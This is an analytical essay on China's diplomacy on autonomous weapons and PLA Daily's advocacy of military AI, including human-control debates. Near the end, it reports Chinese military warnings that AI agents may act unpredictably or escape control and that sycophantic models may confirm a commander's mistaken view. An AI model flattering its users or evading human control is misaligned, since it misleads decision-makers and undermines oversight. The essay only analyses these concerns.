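China's general principles cover more than its proposed ban. The jammed drone is hard to reconcile with the 2021 request that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and Jiang's complaint that AI influences decisions too heavily matches the usual worry about Maven. Neither Jiang nor the 2021 paper specifies how much influence is too much. Other governments have started to discuss this. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants at UN talks in Geneva in 2026 warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. China's proposed ban would not cover decision-support systems, so a rule on them would have to come from talks like these.

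### Why the definition is so narrow

Critics suspect that China wrote the definition to protect its own programmes. On the day its delegation called for a ban in 2018, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. CNAS presented this as part of a pattern of "strategic ambiguity". Lawfare called the definition very narrow, with many exclusions. Even the *Chinese Journal of International Politics* calls it "somewhat narrow", in a passage reproduced in *China's position on autonomous weapons*.

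The timing is weak evidence of motive, because an air force and a diplomatic mission can announce unrelated things on the same day. The effect of the definition is much clearer. Any Chinese swarm that selected its targets or kept its software fixed would be legal, and a ban on use alone would let China develop even weapons that met all five criteria. China would gain credit for supporting a ban while giving up almost no military capability.

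China argued in 2022 that because the technology has civilian as well as military uses, the broader the discussion, the less likely governments are to agree on anything. It also argued that autonomy in one part of a weapon does not make the weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and restrict peaceful technology. China also says autonomy helps weapons survive and adapt on the battlefield. Its model is the convention's protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not other military lasers.

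The laser protocol is a good precedent for a narrow treaty because governments agreed to it, but it does not justify requiring all five criteria at once. A ban on lethal weapons that nobody can control or stop would need only the first three, and would still be short and precise. It might also cover the invented drone during jamming, along with any Chinese drone that works the same way. China has not explained why such a weapon must also be indiscriminate and self-improving to be unacceptable.

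### The summits on responsible military AI

China's conduct outside the convention has been uneven. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed its non-binding call to action. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, BTW Media reported, and China and the United States refused.

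The Spanish text's demands for human control, clear lines of command and thorough risk assessment are much the same as those in China's own papers, so the content alone is unlikely to explain China's refusal. China may have refused because of the venue. In a 2023 report for Tsinghua University on the Hague summit, Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi accused the United States of promoting "responsible AI" to win influence over international rules, and of building small groups that exclude China. That could explain the decision in Seoul, but it is a weaker explanation for A Coruña, where Washington also rejected the text.

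Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes a different explanation from Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, who said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which all would be safer if everyone showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, expressed the same concern in 2016, when he said the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines but might have to reconsider if its rivals did. Zhu Rongsheng (2021) quoted that remark as evidence of the danger on the American side, but the same fear would explain a Chinese refusal equally well.

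The United States publishes more about its own procedures than China does. Its Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. At the Hague summit, a Pentagon official complained that China and Russia had not publicly declared any procedures to ensure their military AI was safe and reliable. Zhu and Su replied that the Americans had more experience with the technology and so would naturally write rules sooner. That may explain a delay, but in saying so they conceded the official's point.

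### Talks with the United States

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a June 2026 Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao calls this an important "red line" and suggests extending it to other nuclear powers and perhaps to the most destructive conventional weapons.

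The commitment to human control over nuclear launches is a statement of principle, with no means of checking compliance. It also covers only the final decision, and Sun thinks that keeping AI out of nuclear command and communications altogether is unrealistic. A person could therefore retain formal control over a launch while relying on software to judge whether an attack was under way. Maven raises the same difficulty with conventional targets.

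In 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One, on military AI in general, passed 166 to 5, and the other, on AI in nuclear command, passed 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The American votes support the Chinese complaint that Washington resists UN rules, although Russia, China's partner, voted the same way.

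Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same Tsinghua collection, suggests that such contacts could include a hotline to help the two governments establish whether a dangerous AI malfunction was real, faked or still spreading. They would leave the question of blame for later. Each side would send a few basic facts, such as when the incident happened, which systems it affected and what had been done to contain it.

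Qi writes that China repeatedly says it will not join an AI arms race, but that in practice neither China nor the United States is willing to show weakness, and each new deployment by one pushes the other to spend more. Qi thinks this could be worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because both countries want to change the military balance in their favour rather than protect what they have. This is an academic's judgement, not Chinese policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the white paper's promise, and it applies to China as much as to the United States.

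### The November 2026 agreement in Geneva

When the parties to the CCW met again in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 21 November they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) named those two and Israel as the opponents.

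In public, China was among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. That wording covers anything from active backing to a lack of objection, and China was not one of the seven countries leading the effort. Because Russia objected from the opening day, China could support a protocol with little risk of having to sign one soon.

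China's position was nonetheless consistent with what it had said before. Its *Working paper* (2025), submitted a year earlier, called the convention the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons and insisted on consensus. Consensus also gives China a veto over the definition. If China holds out for all five criteria until 2028, the protocol it supports would not restrict either country's drones.

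## What the same newspaper tells Chinese officers about AI

In November 2026, while governments in Geneva were discussing limits on autonomous weapons, PLA Daily was urging Chinese officers to adopt military AI faster. On 25 November, China National Radio's website reprinted a PLA Daily commentary by Zhang Xicheng, who compares preparing for AI-driven war to a compulsory exam question that also goes to whoever answers first. Zhang argues that an army that cannot be first or best will lose the initiative, and that one that falls half a step behind will struggle to catch up. In its 2025 white paper, China promised not to join an AI arms race. Zhang's commentary is hard to read as anything but a call to join one, although a single signed article does not set policy.

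### What intelligentisation means

Intelligentisation is the last of three steps that Xi Jinping set out in 2020 for building a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain the steps in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. Mechanisation gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers. Informatisation connects those weapons and turns what they detect into digital data. Intelligentisation then uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

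In an air-defence battery, for example, mechanisation supplies the radar and missiles, and informatisation lets the battery share its radar data with every other battery. Intelligentisation adds software that sorts incoming aircraft by threat and either proposes which battery should fire at which aircraft or makes that choice itself. Intelligentisation covers much of what the Americans are trying to do with Maven and JADC2.

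### What the writers want officers to adopt

On 24 November, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng described a system that would do much the same work as Maven. Algorithms would combine data from across the battlefield in seconds or less, discard unreliable or outdated information, and give commanders a ranked intelligence product instead of raw data. People would concentrate on strategic judgement and weighing values. Zhang and Meng also want drones, scouts and individual soldiers to assess threats without waiting for orders, so that a force can keep working after an enemy hits its headquarters. Kathleen Hicks gave a similar reason for wanting Replicator's drones to operate without a link to their commanders.

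Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng had gone further on 12 November. They want commanders to set the rules of engagement and the limits of authority in advance. Under those rules, large numbers of "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would sense, judge, decide and act by themselves. Sheng and colleagues expect people to move from approving each step ("in the loop") to supervising and intervening ("on the loop"), and perhaps finally "outside the loop". Yet they also call the human the "final arbiter", without explaining how someone outside the loop could arbitrate. Most likely, people would decide on kinds of target before the battle, and no one would approve each attack.

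Another November article, by Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei, is about weapons that learn during a war. A fighter aircraft that had just met an enemy could send what it learned to other fighters within minutes, updating their software while they were still in combat. An enemy's secret weapon might then surprise the PLA only once. Yuan and colleagues also want individual platforms to devise their own responses to unknown threats. This is awkward for Chinese diplomats, whose five criteria for an unacceptable weapon include evolving beyond human expectations. Meeting that criterion alone, however, would not bring a weapon under their proposed ban.

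The troops' use of AI is more modest. In October the PLA Daily reporter Zhang Kejin and two colleagues visited a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. The brigade had added AI to its training simulator. In the exercise they watched, a drone approached the missile site, jamming failed to stop it, and a crew had to track it as it came within a kilometre. Software simulated the enemy and later showed which teams had reacted slowly. In a comment under the report, Zhang wrote that whoever masters a new technology first holds the initiative, but the brigade was using this technology to train people.

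Zhang Xicheng writes that progress is uneven because some units have new equipment but still plan operations from old experience. Without shared data and trained people, Zhang argues, even an advanced machine is only a "technological ornament" (科技摆件). Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang made a similar complaint about American forces in 2020 when listing the obstacles to JADC2. A PLA Daily article of 1 October argues more generally that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone.

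### American programmes as examples to study

The October survey of command systems by Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu is the clearest example of a PLA Daily article that treats American programmes as something to learn from. It opens with a US Air Force experiment at Nellis air base in Nevada that tested whether AI could process battlefield data and suggest actions under pressure. Li and Ji then describe GenAI.mil, which gives American staff generative AI at different levels of secrecy, and a newer "agent network" project. They say that an American system called AMORPHOUS coordinated different types of drone for reconnaissance, jamming and strikes in the war with Iran. They criticise none of this and present it as part of a trend the PLA must follow. Their main reservation, about algorithms magnifying errors, applies to every army.

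Li and Ji are just as relaxed about Russia's use of autonomous weapons. They report that operators of the Geran-2 and Lancet drones need only mark out an area and set limits, and the drones then search for targets and attack by themselves. They cite this as one proof of AI's practical value and mention that it saves manpower, but don't ask who is responsible for the deaths.

Yuan and colleagues praise a "strong power's military" for using a virtual copy of a combat system to update ships' software faster. They do not name the country, but in Chinese military writing the phrase usually refers to the United States. These articles, along with the admiring analysis of Maven published on the same day as Li and Ji's survey, suggest that PLA Daily's specialists see American military AI mainly as a standard to meet.

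### How often the paper insists on human command

Lim's study of PLA Daily shows that its writers persistently leave the final decision to people. Lim narrowed the full collection to about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control, then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave a commander the final decision or the responsibility for it, in words such as "the commander decides".

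| | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles touching on AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

Lim concludes that the more the newspaper writes about intelligent warfare, the more often it insists on human command. The number of articles that do so clearly rose, but their share changed much less. If every article in the lower row also belongs in the upper one, the share rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so most of the increase in articles insisting on human command may come from more writing about command.

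Keyword counts cannot distinguish an author's main argument from a stock phrase near the end of an article, and they do not show what software does inside a PLA headquarters. For example, a search for human authority would probably pick up the article by Sheng and colleagues because they demand "final control" for humans, but they also anticipate people leaving the loop. Lim accepts that the figures measure how often the newspaper uses certain framings and do not replace a close reading.

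Lim's larger argument is that Xi, by removing senior commanders, has left the PLA short of the experienced people its newspaper says should have final authority. Lim thinks the turn to AI reflects Xi's hope that machines can compensate. This is a plausible account of Xi's motives, but the article counts do not test it.

### The dangers Chinese officers read about

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) covers fewer articles than Lim but examines their arguments in more depth. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 referred to the military use of AI. Forty dealt with decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with "cognitive domain operations", which try to influence what people think and feel, and 10 with understanding the battlefield.

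Many of the writers worried that unmanned weapons might escape control or strike first by accident, and that operations might move too fast for political leaders to follow, escalating a crisis against everyone's wishes. They also saw technical limits, since much military data has no labels for a machine to learn from and an enemy will deliberately add false data.

According to Takagi, they still favour AI because they expect it to create new forms of war in which the old problems no longer matter. One comparison is with London's horse-drawn traffic, which left piles of manure in the streets until cars replaced the horses. This comparison fits the dangers on Takagi's list poorly, because cars removed the source of the mess, whereas intelligentised warfare would add more of the machines that might escape control.

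In the RAND study, Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about what the PLA overlooks. They reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA links, along with officers' statements and press reports. The main theme was using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. PLA Daily itself ran one or two articles a month on this. The writers worried about scarce data, weak algorithms, commanders who did not understand AI, and new openings for an enemy, such as hidden backdoors. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or AI acting outside human control, and suggest these may be blind spots.

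The different sources probably explain much of the disagreement. Researchers writing for a technical journal have less reason to discuss how a war might start than do officers writing on a newspaper's theory page. Takagi also does not say how many of the 132 articles discussed escalation, so it may have come up often but briefly. Either way, RAND's finding does not fit PLA Daily in the second half of 2026. Sheng and colleagues warned of an arms race and wrote that highly autonomous offensive weapons could make conflict more likely and damage strategic stability.

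Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao had already discussed the loss of control in August, in an article calling for faster work on military AI agents. The more autonomous an agent is, they write, the harder its behaviour is to predict. They ask who would be responsible if an agent decided to kill, and warn that soldiers who depend on such systems may lose the skills to fight without them. Their remedies include safety cut-offs, ethical red lines and keeping a human in the loop. Sheng and colleagues also want human checks, and would have a system hand over to a person when its confidence is low. Unlike Kong and colleagues, however, they accept that people may eventually leave the loop.

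In June PLA Daily also warned about "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper blamed the way models are trained on human feedback. It said flattering answers could confirm a commander's existing choice and hide the alternatives, leading to strategic miscalculation and civilian harm.

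This danger can undermine the promise that a human will decide, because human approval protects against an error only if the human can notice it. Suppose a commander already believes that an enemy is about to attack, and asks a model to assess the evidence. If the model's answer understates the signs that the enemy is only conducting an exercise, the commander will still make the final decision, as the rules require, but will wrongly think that an independent source has confirmed the threat.

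Other warnings are more mundane. Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin, who want AI to help manage military planning and resources, warn of leaks, cyberattacks and tampered algorithms. A report from a People's Armed Police unit in Guangxi describes a soldier who nearly typed the unit's fitness standards into a commercial chatbot while looking for running advice. The platoon leader stopped him but told him to keep the app and ask only general questions.

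### Is the criticism hypocritical?

An American official could object that the Chinese government condemns the pursuit of military superiority through AI while its military's newspaper tells officers to race for first place. The RAND study quotes Fu Wanjuan, a professor at China's National University of Defense Technology, on the aim of creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". It also quotes Major General Zeng Haiqing on intelligent systems that enable "instant kills".

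The usual reply is that China is responding to a stronger rival and cannot safely hold back alone. In July PLA Daily interviewed Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, who cited an American budget of more than $13 billion for unmanned systems in the 2026 financial year. A government can sincerely want limits on everyone and still arm itself until others accept them. Hicks made the same argument about China to justify Replicator, and Robert Work made it about America's rivals in general in 2016.

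This reply is a better argument for keeping up than for getting ahead. Fu wants a gap in China's favour, and Zhang Shuangxi says China is already level with the world's best in AI and ahead in some fields. Sheng and colleagues attribute intelligentisation to competition, advances in technology and the PLA's own need for faster decisions, and they deny that it is merely a passive response to the threat of war. On their account, the PLA would have reasons to build these systems even if the Americans slowed down.

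The criticism could be true even if it is hypocritical. If a fast American targeting network makes a first strike more tempting, it does so whatever the PLA builds. The inconsistency matters more for judging China's promises of restraint, and both governments are open to the same criticism when each treats its own programme as defence and the other's as a bid for dominance.

### Three explanations for the criticism

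PLA Daily's October articles address Chinese officers in technical detail and leave out the school in Minab. Propaganda meant mainly for foreign readers would presumably appear where foreigners would see it and use the most damaging examples. The Defence Ministry's answer about Venezuela and Iran, addressed to an international audience, fits that description well, but the October articles do not.

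The newspaper's articles are better evidence that their writers sincerely fear American power and respect American capabilities than that they believe Washington seeks hegemony, though Lim's caution about private beliefs still applies. Worries about escalation and loss of control appear year after year in articles for a professional Chinese audience. Yuan and colleagues also advise the PLA to study when and how enemy platforms update their software in combat, so that it can disrupt the updates. Officers who thought American systems were harmless would have little reason to plan this.

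The best explanation for the autumn articles is that their writers use foreign programmes to argue for change at home. Li and Ji cite American, Russian and Ukrainian examples, then demand that the PLA keep up, and Zhang Shuangxi's interview pairs the American budget with a call for technological self-reliance. Most of the writers want more than investment, however. Zhang Xicheng asks for shared data, realistic training and officers who understand algorithms, and complains about units that already have the equipment. If the writers were lobbying for money, their articles might cluster before budget decisions, but Lim's yearly totals are too coarse to show whether they do.
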